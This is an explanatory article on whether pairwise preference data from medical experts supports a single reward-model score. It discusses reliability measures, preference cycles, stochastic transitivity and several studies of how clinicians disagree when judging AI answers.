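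The same thing can happen with fitted scores. If half of the experts always choose answer 1 and the other half always choose answer 2, more comparisons only make the tie look more certain. Crompvoets and colleagues note that the SSR may overstate reliability when judges perceive different true qualities. Splitting a large panel randomly in half doesn't solve this, because each half will contain roughly the same mix of opinions.

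### What to check in reward-model data

Reward-model datasets rarely contain enough comparisons of each answer for any of these calculations. Judges in schools compare each essay ten or more times, but most answers in a reward-model dataset appear in only one comparison, so their scores have no usable standard error for the SSR formula.

A neural reward model's scores may still be reliable, because the model uses what it learns from some answers to score others. A developer can test this by adapting the split-half method. The developer divides the experts at random into two groups, trains a separate reward model on each group's choices, and has both models score the same new answers. The developer then measures how often the two models agree about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. A correlation across all prompts could be misleading, because two models built from the same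 language model might both score answers to some prompts higher than answers to others for arbitrary reasons.

The models will disagree somewhat because each has less data. To measure this, the developer can train another two models on random halves of the comparisons, so that every expert contributes to both. If these models agree with each other more than the models trained on separate experts do, the extra disagreement probably comes from differences between the experts. This works best if the developer assigned prompts to experts at random. Otherwise, one group may have judged mostly cardiology prompts and the other mostly mental health prompts. Repeating the splits several times also helps, since one division of a small panel may be unusual.

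High agreement between the two models would be only partly reassuring. Because they start from the same language model, they may agree more than the experts do. They may also both have learned the same shortcut, such as giving longer answers higher scores. Three psychiatrists can't be split into two comparable groups, so a developer would have to train one model per psychiatrist, each on only a third of the data.

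Another option is to collect many comparisons for a few prompts. If a language model writes 20 answers to a prompt, comparing each one ten times takes 100 judgements, because every judgement involves two answers. If the developer chooses the pairs at random, they can calculate an SSR for the fitted scores and see how well the reward model's scores correlate with them. If the reliability is 0.8, even a reward model that gave every answer its true score would have an expected correlation of only √0.8, or about 0.89.

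## Testing whether one quality explains the choices

A reliable score can still be a compromise between experts who want different things, so a developer needs other evidence that one number per answer is enough. The table lists four ways to look for that evidence, all of which need more than the usual single label per pair.

| Test | Data it needs | Result if one score per answer is enough |
|---|---|---|
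| Count cycles | All three comparisons among three answers to one prompt, preferably repeated | Cycles appear only as often as random error produces them |
| Check whether log-odds add up | Many judgements of each of the three pairs | The A–C gap equals the A–B gap plus the B–C gap |
| Look for one dominant factor | Each expert's win rates for the same answers or models | Every expert's win rates follow the same list of scores |
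| Compare choices with separate criteria | A choice and a rating on each criterion from the same expert | One set of weights for the criteria predicts everyone's choices |

### Counting cycles

A cycle needs three answers to the same question, but the first two comparisons can rule one out. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which describes a large dataset of preferences between long answers, points out that if B beats both A and C, no result between A and C can complete a cycle. The meaning of a cycle rate therefore depends on which trios are counted. A judge who tossed a coin would produce cycles in 25% of all trios, but in 50% of the trios where a cycle was still possible after two comparisons. For language models acting as judges, the reported rates ranged from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. An equivalent figure for doctors is hard to find.

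With more than three answers, we can draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. *ELSPR* (2025), a method for cleaning data from language-model judges, finds groups in which we can follow the arrows from any answer to any other, and filters out the preferences that cause them. The remaining data fit a ranking better, but cleaning the data this way also removes some of the evidence that a single ranking might be wrong.

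A few cycles are not much evidence against a single score, because random error produces them too. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, and experts prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% and A to C 84.5%. If we collect one choice for each pair, the chance of each cycle is:

- A over B, B over C, C over A: 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.155 = 7.6%
- B over A, C over B, A over C: 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.845 = 7.6%

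About 15% of trios would therefore contain a cycle even though one score per answer explains everything. The two directions are equally likely, and this holds for any Bradley–Terry scores. Dividing one chance by the other gives the product of the odds around the circle, and the score differences in that product cancel out:

e^((r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A))) = e⁰ = 1

A researcher can learn more from the direction of the cycles than from their number. If most of the cycles run the same way, the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

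### How one person can prefer in a circle

Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) showed how a sensible rule for weighing two attributes can produce a cycle without random error. In his example, an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores aren't perfectly reliable. The employer picks the applicant with the higher score if the two scores differ by more than 3 points, and the more experienced applicant otherwise.

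A doctor could treat safety and clarity in the same way, picking the safer answer if the safety ratings differ by more than one point and the clearer answer otherwise.

| | Safety | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 7 | 9 |
| Answer B | 8 | 7 |
| Answer C | 9 | 5 |

An expert prefers A to B and B to C for their clarity, because each pair differs by only one point in safety. But C is two points safer than A, so she prefers C to A. She could make the same three choices every time she is asked.

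Tversky tested the idea with five gambles, each of which paid a prize if a spinner landed on the black part of a disc. From gamble a to gamble e, the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Neighbouring discs looked almost the same, so he expected people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours and the better chance of winning when comparing a with e. He screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight who seemed to choose this way, and had them judge every pair 20 times over five weeks.

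One student preferred a to b 75% of the time, b to c 85%, c to d 80% and d to e 85%, but also preferred e to a 85% of the time. Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices, always in the direction Tversky had predicted. When he explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

He found something similar when students chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. He again selected the students who seemed to use a threshold, who were 15 of the 36, and designed the applicants around each student's apparent threshold. Their choices formed cycles in 30.7% of the trios of applicants. A consistent order with random error predicted 19.9%, and the threshold rule predicted 30.2%.

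A doctor can produce a cycle even when she takes small differences into account. Suppose she compares the same three answers one attribute at a time, counting 0.75 for each point of difference in clarity and the square of the difference in safety. Between A and B, A's advantage in clarity counts 1.5 and B's advantage in safety counts 1, so A wins. B beats C by the same margin. Between A and C, A's advantage in clarity counts 3 but C's advantage in safety counts 4, so C wins.

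Tversky proved that, with three or more attributes, this kind of comparison is certain to avoid cycles only if every difference counts in direct proportion to its size. The doctor would then make the same choices by giving each answer a weighted total and picking the higher one.

This limits what we can conclude when there are no cycles. A doctor who always counts safety twice as heavily as clarity cares about two qualities, but one score per answer explains her choices perfectly. Another doctor with the opposite weights would be just as consistent, and would often choose differently. (Pooling the choices of several consistent doctors can even create a cycle that none of them has.)

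Later researchers disputed Tversky's statistics. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 1985 Iverson and Falmagne corrected an error in his test and found significant cycles for only one of the eight students. Using newer methods, Ranyard and colleagues found them for three of the eight. They also reanalysed Tversky's data together with four replications. Of the 116 participants, 41 (35%) made choices that strongly supported a model with cycles, although 26 of the others had never gone on to the main experiment. However, Birnbaum (2010) found in four new studies that very few people produced the cycles predicted by a similar threshold rule.

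Tversky and the researchers who replicated his work used gambles designed to produce cycles, and Tversky selected the people most likely to produce them. The experiments are good evidence that some people have stable cycles. But we can't use them to estimate how common cycles are when doctors compare medical answers, which differ in many ways at once and don't vary in regular steps.

### Checking the percentages

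Preferences can also be inconsistent with a single score without forming a cycle. Suppose again that experts prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The table shows how often they must prefer A to C under different assumptions.

| Assumption | A over C |
|---|---|
| Every choice comes from a consistent ranking, but the ranking can vary between experts or occasions | At least 40% |
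| The majority preferences form one order | At least 50% |
| Each answer has one score, and the chance of winning rises with the score gap along some fixed curve | At least 70% |
| The Bradley–Terry model, in which that curve is the logistic function | 84.5% |

The figure of 40% follows because 30% of the rankings put B above A and 30% put C above B. Even if no ranking does both, the remaining 40% must have A first, B second and C third. Psychologists call the condition in the second row weak stochastic transitivity and the one in the third row strong stochastic transitivity.

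At 75%, one score per answer could still work with a curve other than the logistic one. At 60%, no fixed curve would work.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether the choices of seven language models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, such as picking the funnier joke or the city with more people. For each trio of items, the researchers measured how far the A–C percentage fell short of the required minimum. They compared the average shortfall with the shortfall in data simulated from a single ranking, without assuming any particular curve. In almost every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was larger than a single ranking could explain. They conclude that a language model's choices often mix several consistent rankings.

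The results for city populations suggest that uneven noise could explain some of these failures. For one small model, OLMo 3 7B, explaining the choices about which city was larger took the equivalent of almost five rankings. A city has only one population, so these rankings can't represent different values. The model may have learned more about some cities than others, which would make some comparisons noisier. The test assumes that errors are independent and equally large for every item, so uneven noise can make choices fail it. Near-copies, like the two answers that differed only by a spelling mistake, can also cause failures.

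These tests also need a lot of data. Fifty items form 1,225 pairs, and Chawla and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and with four different wordings, which makes at least 9,800 choices per task from each model. Doctors couldn't do this for a whole dataset, but they could do it for a few prompts. Five answers form only ten pairs, so if 20 doctors each judged every pair, they would make 200 comparisons in total. To estimate each percentage precisely, a developer would need more doctors or repeat judgements.

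A ranking can't contain a cycle, so a doctor who ranked three answers at once would have to resolve any inconsistency before the researcher saw it. Ranking also may not save time. When Langerman and colleagues had annotators sort three wireframes, it took them much longer, and their order for second and third place was much less reliable than their order for first and second.

Rankings can also help identify the mix of expert types behind a dataset. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise choices alone aren't enough to do this, and that rankings of at least three answers are needed.

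### Looking for one dominant factor

If every expert judges many of the same things, we can compare the experts with each other instead of pooling their judgements. Langerman and colleagues did this for their 18 annotators, most of whom had judged around 3,500 pairs. They calculated each reconstruction method's win rate with each annotator, converted the rates to log-odds, and put them in a table with one row per method and one column per annotator.

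If one quality explained all the choices, each annotator's column would be a multiple of the same list of scores. One annotator's log-odds for three methods might be 2, 1 and −1, and a less consistent annotator's might be 1, 0.5 and −0.5. A column with 1, 2 and −1 would not fit, because that annotator puts the first two methods in the opposite order.

Langerman and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which finds the single list that reproduces as much of the table as possible, then the list that best reproduces what is left over. The first list accounted for about 85% of the variance and the second for only 5%. The ranking from the first list had a Kendall correlation of more than 0.93 with the Bradley–Terry ranking, so the two rankings put at least 96% of pairs of methods in the same order.

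A single score works well here, as we would expect when the methods differ so much in quality. They ranged from correct models with a few extra lines, which won up to 88% of their comparisons, to failed reconstructions, which won as few as 22%. Even annotators with quite different priorities would notice differences this large. We would also expect the two rankings to be similar because they come from the same choices.

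The remaining variance could still matter. Variance is in squared units, so a factor that explains 5% of it is about a quarter as large as one that explains 85% (√(5/85) = 0.24). The smaller factor is still large enough to reverse the order of two methods of similar quality. Langerman and colleagues conclude that annotators don't share a single preference, since some cared more about corners and others about edges.

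Both findings can be true, because one score can separate good reconstructions from terrible ones even when annotators disagree about which of two good ones is better. Reward models often have to make the finer distinction, because they score several answers from the same language model.

### Clinicians' choices and their own safety ratings

In medicine, a developer also wants to know whether the single score tracks safety. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, studied this with data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians judge medical answers from language models. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. A rating of −1 or −2 meant a clinically meaningful failure.

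Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety. Their most direct evidence comes from 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician chose between two answers and rated both. Elhassan and colleagues report how often the chosen answer was worse and how often it was no better, and the other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated better | Rated equal | Chosen answer rated worse |
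|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Managing uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

When clinicians rated one answer as more harmless, they chose it about 93% of the time (54.0% out of 58.0% of all comparisons). For accuracy, the figure was about 97%. Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that the chosen answer was no better on harmlessness in 46.0% of comparisons, but most of these were ties. A clinician who thinks both answers are perfectly harmless has to choose on some other basis, which doesn't mean she undervalues safety.

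These percentages may be too high, since the same person made the choice and gave the ratings. A clinician who already likes an answer may rate it more generously on every criterion. In 19.8% of comparisons, though, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria.

Elhassan and colleagues also tested how well different kinds of information predicted the choices. They measured this with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

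pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the model / log-likelihood of guessing)

It is 0 if the model does no better than guessing 50–50, and it approaches 1 as the model becomes certain and correct. The last column below converts it into the probability the model typically gave to the clinician's choice (a geometric mean).

| Differences between the two answers | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
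| Refusing to answer or referring the case on | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features, and say these features outweigh safety. The label doesn't fit completeness, because an answer about the dizzy father that didn't mention when to call an ambulance would be both incomplete and less safe.

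The ratings also overlap too much for us to say which kind matters more. Adding accuracy and harmlessness to the surface features raises the pseudo-R² by 0.143, and adding the surface features to accuracy and harmlessness raises it by 0.180. Either group can provide the remaining 0.408, more than half of the total, on its own. Elhassan and colleagues ignore this overlap when they give safety a share of 48.3% and surface features a share of 51.6%.

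### Why a preferred model can fail more often

Elhassan and colleagues also compare whole models. GPT-OSS 120B had the highest preference score, and 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were failures. They contrast it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a "more conservative" model that had a failure rate of 7.2% and the second-highest preference score. The two scores differed by only 0.09, so under the Bradley–Terry model, clinicians would prefer GPT-OSS about 52% of the time. This shows that two models can be almost equally popular and differ a lot in safety, but it isn't evidence that clinicians prefer less safe models.

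Elhassan and colleagues report a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the scores and failure rates for the 12 models in their main table give a correlation of about −0.06, or practically none.

Even a correlation near zero is hard to interpret, because the models answered different questions. Only models that could read images received the questions about ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), where 89.9% of responses failed on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 0.5% in endocrinology. A model with harder questions will fail more often, but it won't necessarily lose more comparisons, because its opponent answers the same questions. Failure rates and preference scores could therefore be unrelated even if clinicians chose the safer answer every time. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge that their table isn't a direct comparison between models.

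The claim that preference is a poor proxy for safety is therefore too strong for individual comparisons and largely untested for whole models. The narrower claim that one preference score can't recover the separate criteria does hold up, because an answer that won for being safer gets the same label as one that was just as safe as its rival but clearer. When the harmlessness ratings differed, clinicians chose the less safe answer about 7% of the time, which could matter a great deal if the difference was a dangerous dose.

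If all clinicians weighed accuracy, harmlessness and clarity in the same way, one number per answer would explain their choices well. The single-quality assumption would be true, but the number would not be a valid measure of safety. To test whether clinicians share a standard, a researcher could estimate the weights separately for each clinician and check whether these separate weights predict new choices better than common weights do.

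Elhassan and colleagues did something similar for specialties. The share they attribute to surface features ranged from 54.1% in internal medicine to 66.4% in urology. But the specialties also judged different questions, so we can't tell from this whether urologists have different standards.

They also propose a way to bring safety back into the ranking: reverse the label whenever a clinician chose one answer but rated the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refit the Bradley–Terry model. This uses information that the choice leaves out, but it lets a one-point difference on one criterion override everything else the clinician considered. Reward models that score each criterion separately make reversing labels unnecessary.

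### Length and formatting

In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians typed in their own medical questions. For each question, they read answers from two randomly chosen language models and picked one, declared a tie, or chose neither. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had recorded 1,571 preferences.

Only 153 of these preferences came with a reason. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy and clinical validity. Clinicians may still care at least as much about accuracy as about detail, because accuracy can't be a reason to choose between two accurate answers. The clinicians who explained their choices may also differ from those who didn't.

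The reasons depended on the type of question. Presentation and clarity made up 60% of the reasons for questions about communicating with patients, while depth and detail made up 75% for questions about documentation. The numbers behind these percentages must be small, but the pattern makes sense, because a doctor wants different things from an explanation for a patient and a template for her notes. A reward model can allow for this with a single score, because its input includes the prompt as well as the answer. It can't allow for differences between doctors unless its input also identifies who is choosing.

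Clinicians may also have had little time to judge accuracy. They spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters and the others 3,804, so reading both in full would take about five minutes at a normal pace. Many probably skimmed, which would favour answers that look thorough or are easy to scan.

To check for such effects, Wu and colleagues added style to the Bradley–Terry model:

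log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + Σ (weight × difference in style feature)

Here r is the score of the language model that wrote the answer, and the style features are length, headers, lists, bold text and citations. The models' scores with and without the adjustment for style correlated at 0.96. Wu and colleagues conclude that style has little effect on the rankings.

Individual choices were more sensitive to formatting. The weight for bold text was 0.631, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.297 to 1.008. If two models were equally good, clinicians would choose an answer with one standard deviation more bold text about 65% of the time. They would choose an answer with one standard deviation more lists only about 40% of the time. Bold text may partly reflect good organisation, so these figures don't prove that formatting alone swayed anyone.

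Length had a weight of 0.118, with a confidence interval from −0.073 to 0.322. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that length doesn't contribute meaningfully to perceived quality. But the top of the interval would give the longer answer a 58% chance of winning, so a modest effect remains possible. Also, if a model always writes long answers, its own score r could include any benefit from their length.

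Elhassan and colleagues also found that clinicians tended to prefer longer answers. A model's preference score had a correlation of 0.62 with its accuracy among shorter answers, but only 0.01 among longer ones. They report that 49.7% of longer answers failed on harmlessness, compared with 22.6% of shorter ones. These rates are hard to reconcile with their main table, where no model fails more than 18.0% of the time. The longer answers may also have been responses to harder questions, so we can't conclude that length itself makes an answer more dangerous.

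The correlation of 0.96 applies to whole models, but a reward model has to score single answers. Suppose two equally good models each use bold text in half their answers, and clinicians always choose the answer with more of it. Each model wins half its comparisons, and adjusting for bold text doesn't change either model's score. But a reward model trained on those choices would learn to score answers with more bold text higher.

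## How and why medical experts disagree

In MedArena, clinicians judged answers to their own questions, so we can't tell whether another doctor would have made the same choices. Finding out requires several experts to judge the same material. Studies in which many doctors compared the same pairs of AI answers are hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as rating answers, checking them against criteria, choosing between treatments and grading medical images.

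### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 prompts from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. They varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models answered every prompt, giving 360 answers. After spending 90 minutes reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings, three psychiatrists rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

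The table gives the single-rater ICC and Krippendorff's alpha for each factor, along with each psychiatrist's average rating.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
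| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues follow a convention that treats an ICC below 0.40 as poor, and every factor's ICC is well below that. The ICCs may be low partly because the answers didn't differ much in quality. If nearly all the answers are about equally good, the ICC will be low even when the psychiatrists' ratings are close together. This probably matters most for the two harm factors, where the average ratings were around 4 or higher.

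Jafari and colleagues also measured disagreement in scale points, as the average distance of the three ratings from their mean. If two psychiatrists give a 4 and the third gives a 3, the average distance is 0.44. It averaged 0.598 for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for answers about ADHD, a gap of 0.137 (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256). They conclude that the psychiatrists' disagreement was greatest on the topics most important for safety.

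That is plausible, but the gap is small, and the figure for answers about hallucinations was slightly higher than for those about suicide (0.602). If the researchers chose to test suicide and ADHD after seeing the results for all ten types of problem, the test also overstates the evidence.

### Strict raters and opposite preferences

The boundaries factor measures how clearly an answer explains the model's limits and when to see a professional. Its alpha of −0.203 means that the psychiatrists' ratings of the same answer were, on average, further apart than if all the ratings had been shuffled at random. Jafari and colleagues say that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others systematically scored it low, but alpha can be negative without this pattern.

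Suppose one psychiatrist gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2. If we count disagreement as the squared difference, it is 2² = 4 on every answer. If we shuffle all the ratings together, about half of the random pairs contain two equal ratings and half contain a 4 and a 2, so the expected disagreement is about 2:

α = 1 − 4/2 = −1

This is about as low as alpha can go with two raters. Yet neither psychiatrist rates one answer above another, so their ratings never imply opposite preferences. If a third psychiatrist also gives every answer a 4, alpha is about −0.5.

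The real ratings were close to this. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%), while Rater A's ratings ranged from 3 to 5. Jafari and colleagues point out that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but C gave a 2 nearly every time, whatever A's rating. If we pick two answers at random, there is an 85% chance that C gave both a 2 and so expressed no preference between them on this factor.

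The ICC for boundaries is also positive, though tiny. This means that when one psychiatrist rated an answer above their own average, the others tended to rate it slightly above theirs too.

By a rough estimate, differences in strictness account for 60–70% of the variance in the ratings for boundaries. The three psychiatrists' averages have a variance of 0.82. The variance within each psychiatrist's ratings was about 0.5 for A and 0.2 for C, judging by the reported distributions, and probably averaged between 0.3 and 0.6 across all three. Removing the differences in strictness would raise the ICC from 0.087 to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3. Comparisons would therefore remove most of the disagreement about boundaries, but agreement on what was left would still be poor.

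### Signs of different priorities

Jafari and colleagues interpret Rater C's high harm scores as a sign that C saw more danger in the answers than the other two psychiatrists did, but in their printed rubric a 5 means "no foreseeable harm". If the psychiatrists used the scale as printed, C was the most lenient of the three on harm, though the strictest on boundaries and empathy.

Greater strictness on one factor wouldn't by itself lead psychiatrists to opposite choices, though it looks like a difference in priorities. If each psychiatrist's overall view is a weighted total of the factors, strictness on one factor cancels in a comparison, just as overall strictness does. To choose differently, the psychiatrists would have to weigh the factors differently or disagree about which answer is better on some factor.

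The correlations between each psychiatrist's scores give some evidence for this. The correlation between empathy and boundaries was 0.901 for B, 0.397 for A and 0.051 for C. Adding a constant to someone's scores doesn't change a correlation, so these differences can't come from strictness alone. But C's correlation may be low partly because 92% of C's boundaries scores were identical, and B's may be high because B gave every factor a score close to an overall impression. The psychiatrists clearly used the form differently, but it is less clear how often they would have preferred different answers.

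Jafari and colleagues also interviewed each psychiatrist for 45–60 minutes after the ratings were finished. They describe three outlooks:

- Expert A looked at safety before anything else and asked whether a response could hurt someone.
- Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make someone close the chat.
- Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which the model can't see, and wanted it to remind people that it is an AI and not a professional.

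These outlooks could produce opposite choices. Suppose a user hints at self-harm. One answer gives a crisis number straight away and little else, while another opens warmly, with a question about what happened, and gives the number at the end. Expert A might prefer the short answer and Expert B the warm one. The interviews don't show how often this would happen. Wu's experiment with switched responses showed that people can give convincing reasons for choices they never made.

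The disagreement about boundaries may also have come partly from the rating form. C gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues call this a genuine disagreement about values. But under their rubric, an answer scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and 4 if it clearly states the model's role. An answer that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep has no obvious score. C's reading seems closer to the rubric's wording than A's, and separate questions about disclaimers and overstepping might have removed much of the disagreement.

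The ratings are public, so a researcher could test directly whether the psychiatrists' preferences conflict by counting how often two of them put a pair of answers to the same prompt in opposite orders. Each prompt has four answers, which form six pairs, so there are 540 pairs in total. The researcher could do this for each of the eight factors and for their average. Jafari and colleagues don't report this count. It would still include occasion noise, because each psychiatrist rated each answer only once.

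### Yes/no grades from 186 physicians

For HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians checked language models' answers against written criteria and marked each criterion as met or not met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these grades from 186 physicians. Nearly all cases, each consisting of one answer checked against one criterion, had exactly two graders. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

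Borgohain and Mariathas then split the variance in the grades by source. The physician accounted for 2.4% of it, the criterion being checked accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was residual. Level differences between the physicians were therefore much smaller than among the psychiatrists, perhaps because graders' levels can differ less on a yes/no question about a specific criterion than on a five-point scale for boundaries.

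Borgohain and Mariathas describe the residual as pattern differences plus occasion noise. This overstates the disagreement, because their model has no term for the case. If both physicians say that one answer advises emergency care and another doesn't, they agree completely. But the difference between the answers isn't due to the physician or the criterion, so the model includes it in the residual.

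We can estimate how much of the residual is of this kind. If we count "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, the squared difference between two grades of the same case is 1 when the physicians disagree and 0 when they agree. Two physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, so the average squared difference is about 0.22. The variance within a case is half that, or about 0.11. Subtracting this from the total gives the following breakdown.

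| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness of the physician | 0.004 | 2% |
| Criterion | 0.029 | 16% |
| Other real differences between cases | 0.042 | 23% |
| Remaining disagreement about the same case | 0.106 | 59% |

A bit over a quarter of the residual therefore reflects differences between cases that physicians agree on. The remaining disagreement, 59% of the total, is still large and includes both pattern differences and occasion noise.

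Physicians agreed about equally well in HealthBench and MedHELM, another medical benchmark, when agreement is measured the same way. MedHELM's ICC of 0.43 is the share of variance that clinicians agree on. The comparable HealthBench figure, from the same breakdown, is 39%, which combines the shares due to the criterion and to other differences between cases. Borgohain and Mariathas wrongly compare the 0.43 with their 2.4%, which is the share of variance due to differences between physicians.

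Physicians can also split on a grade without preferring opposite answers. If one physician marks both answers as meeting a criterion and another passes only the first, they disagree about the second answer, but neither has rated it above the first. Their grades favour opposite answers only if each physician passes a different one. If splits on the two answers were independent, this would happen in about 2 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 2.4% of pairs. But a physician who gives both answers the same grade would often still prefer one, so physicians could disagree much more often if asked to choose.

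### Missing facts and medical uncertainty

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which cases would divide physicians. Medical specialty, the wording of the criterion and the text of the answer helped little. The best predictor they found was whether the user's question left out important information. In a separate exercise, HealthBench's physicians had classified some prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

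| Kind of prompt | Cases with a split | Odds of a split, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | – |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% | 1.01 times (95% CI 0.82–1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 times (95% CI 2.13–3.06) |

When a prompt leaves out facts, each doctor has to fill them in. Expert B told Jafari and colleagues that a rater has to imagine who will receive the answer, and that two raters may imagine different people. In the question about the dizzy father, one doctor might picture a man who lives alone and has already fallen, and another might picture a man whose daughter checks his blood pressure every morning. The doctors could choose different answers even if they agree about what each man needs.

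It is more surprising that genuine medical ambiguity made no difference. Doctors may easily agree that an answer should admit uncertainty when they all know the evidence is unclear. Physicians had also already classified the prompts in this group as ambiguous by consensus, so the result may not hold for questions where one doctor thinks the evidence is settled and another doesn't.

The comparison doesn't prove that missing context causes the disagreement, because the analysis doesn't adjust for which criteria the physicians were checking. Vague prompts may come with criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether the answer included the right questions.

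### When doctors choose between treatments

Doctors can also disagree a lot when they choose between two options. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) had 25 US physicians each make the same 50 decisions. In one case, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding in the brain. She might survive, possibly with serious disability. The parents want treatment to continue, but several clinicians think the treatment has become disproportionate. The physician must either continue intensive care or remove the breathing tube and keep the baby comfortable.

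Fleiss' kappa was 0.244, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 62%. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the votes. The median split was 18 physicians to 7, judging by the reported entropy (a measure of how evenly the votes divided).

Agreement between individual pairs of physicians ranged from 38% to 82%. With only 50 cases, this spread is not enough to show that some physicians share values and others have opposite ones. Even if every pair agreed 62% of the time in the long run, chance would move a typical pair's figure by about 7 points, and a range from roughly 42% to 82% would be unsurprising across the 300 possible pairs.

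Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight each physician gave to four values: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and fairness. For 11 of the 25 physicians, they could reject the hypothesis that all four had equal weight. If every physician had weighted the values equally, we would expect only about one such rejection by chance. This is good evidence that many physicians' choices followed some values more than others. It doesn't show that the physicians' priorities differed, because all 11 could have favoured the same value.

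Even a consistent difference between doctors' choices might not come from a difference in values. A doctor who expects a baby to be severely disabled may choose comfort care, while a more hopeful colleague with the same values chooses a ventilator. Doctors also disagree about which values a decision involves. When eight physicians labelled each option as promoting, violating or neutral towards each value, pairs of physicians gave the same label only 59% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a value was relevant.

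The cases were also designed to be divisive. Physicians rejected 60 of the 110 candidate cases they reviewed, often because the right decision depended more on clinical evidence than on values, so we can't use the 62% to predict how often doctors would agree about ordinary medical answers. Some of the disagreement may also be occasion noise, because each physician answered each case only once.

The study weakens the hope that doctors who see the same facts and choose between the same two options will mostly agree. The physicians were often divided even though the case descriptions included the wishes of the patient or family.

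### Agreeing on the order but not the diagnosis

Studies of retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease in premature babies, gave a much more encouraging result. The disease makes blood vessels in the retina grow abnormally. Doctors call it "plus disease" when the vessels are very wide and twisted, and "pre-plus" when the changes are milder. The Ophthalmologist's *ROP Variability Across Norway* (2026) notes that a diagnosis of plus disease often tips the decision towards treatment.

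In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2016), Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues asked eight experts to classify images as plus, pre-plus or normal. Their mean weighted kappa was only 0.30. But each expert tended to be consistently stricter or more lenient than the others, which suggested that they were judging the same range of severity with different cutoffs.

A model containing only the image and the expert explained 82% of the variance in ratings in one set of 100 images and 66% in another set of 34. In the earlier breakdown of a rating, the image term corresponds to shared quality and the expert term to level. The other two parts, pattern and error, could together account for no more than about a fifth of the variance in the first set and a third in the second.

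In a companion paper, Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) had six experts classify the 34 images and also compare them in pairs. For the classifications, the mean weighted kappa between pairs of experts was 0.27 (range 0.06 to 0.63). When the researchers turned each expert's comparisons into a ranking of severity, the mean correlation between experts' rankings was 0.84 (range 0.74 to 0.93).

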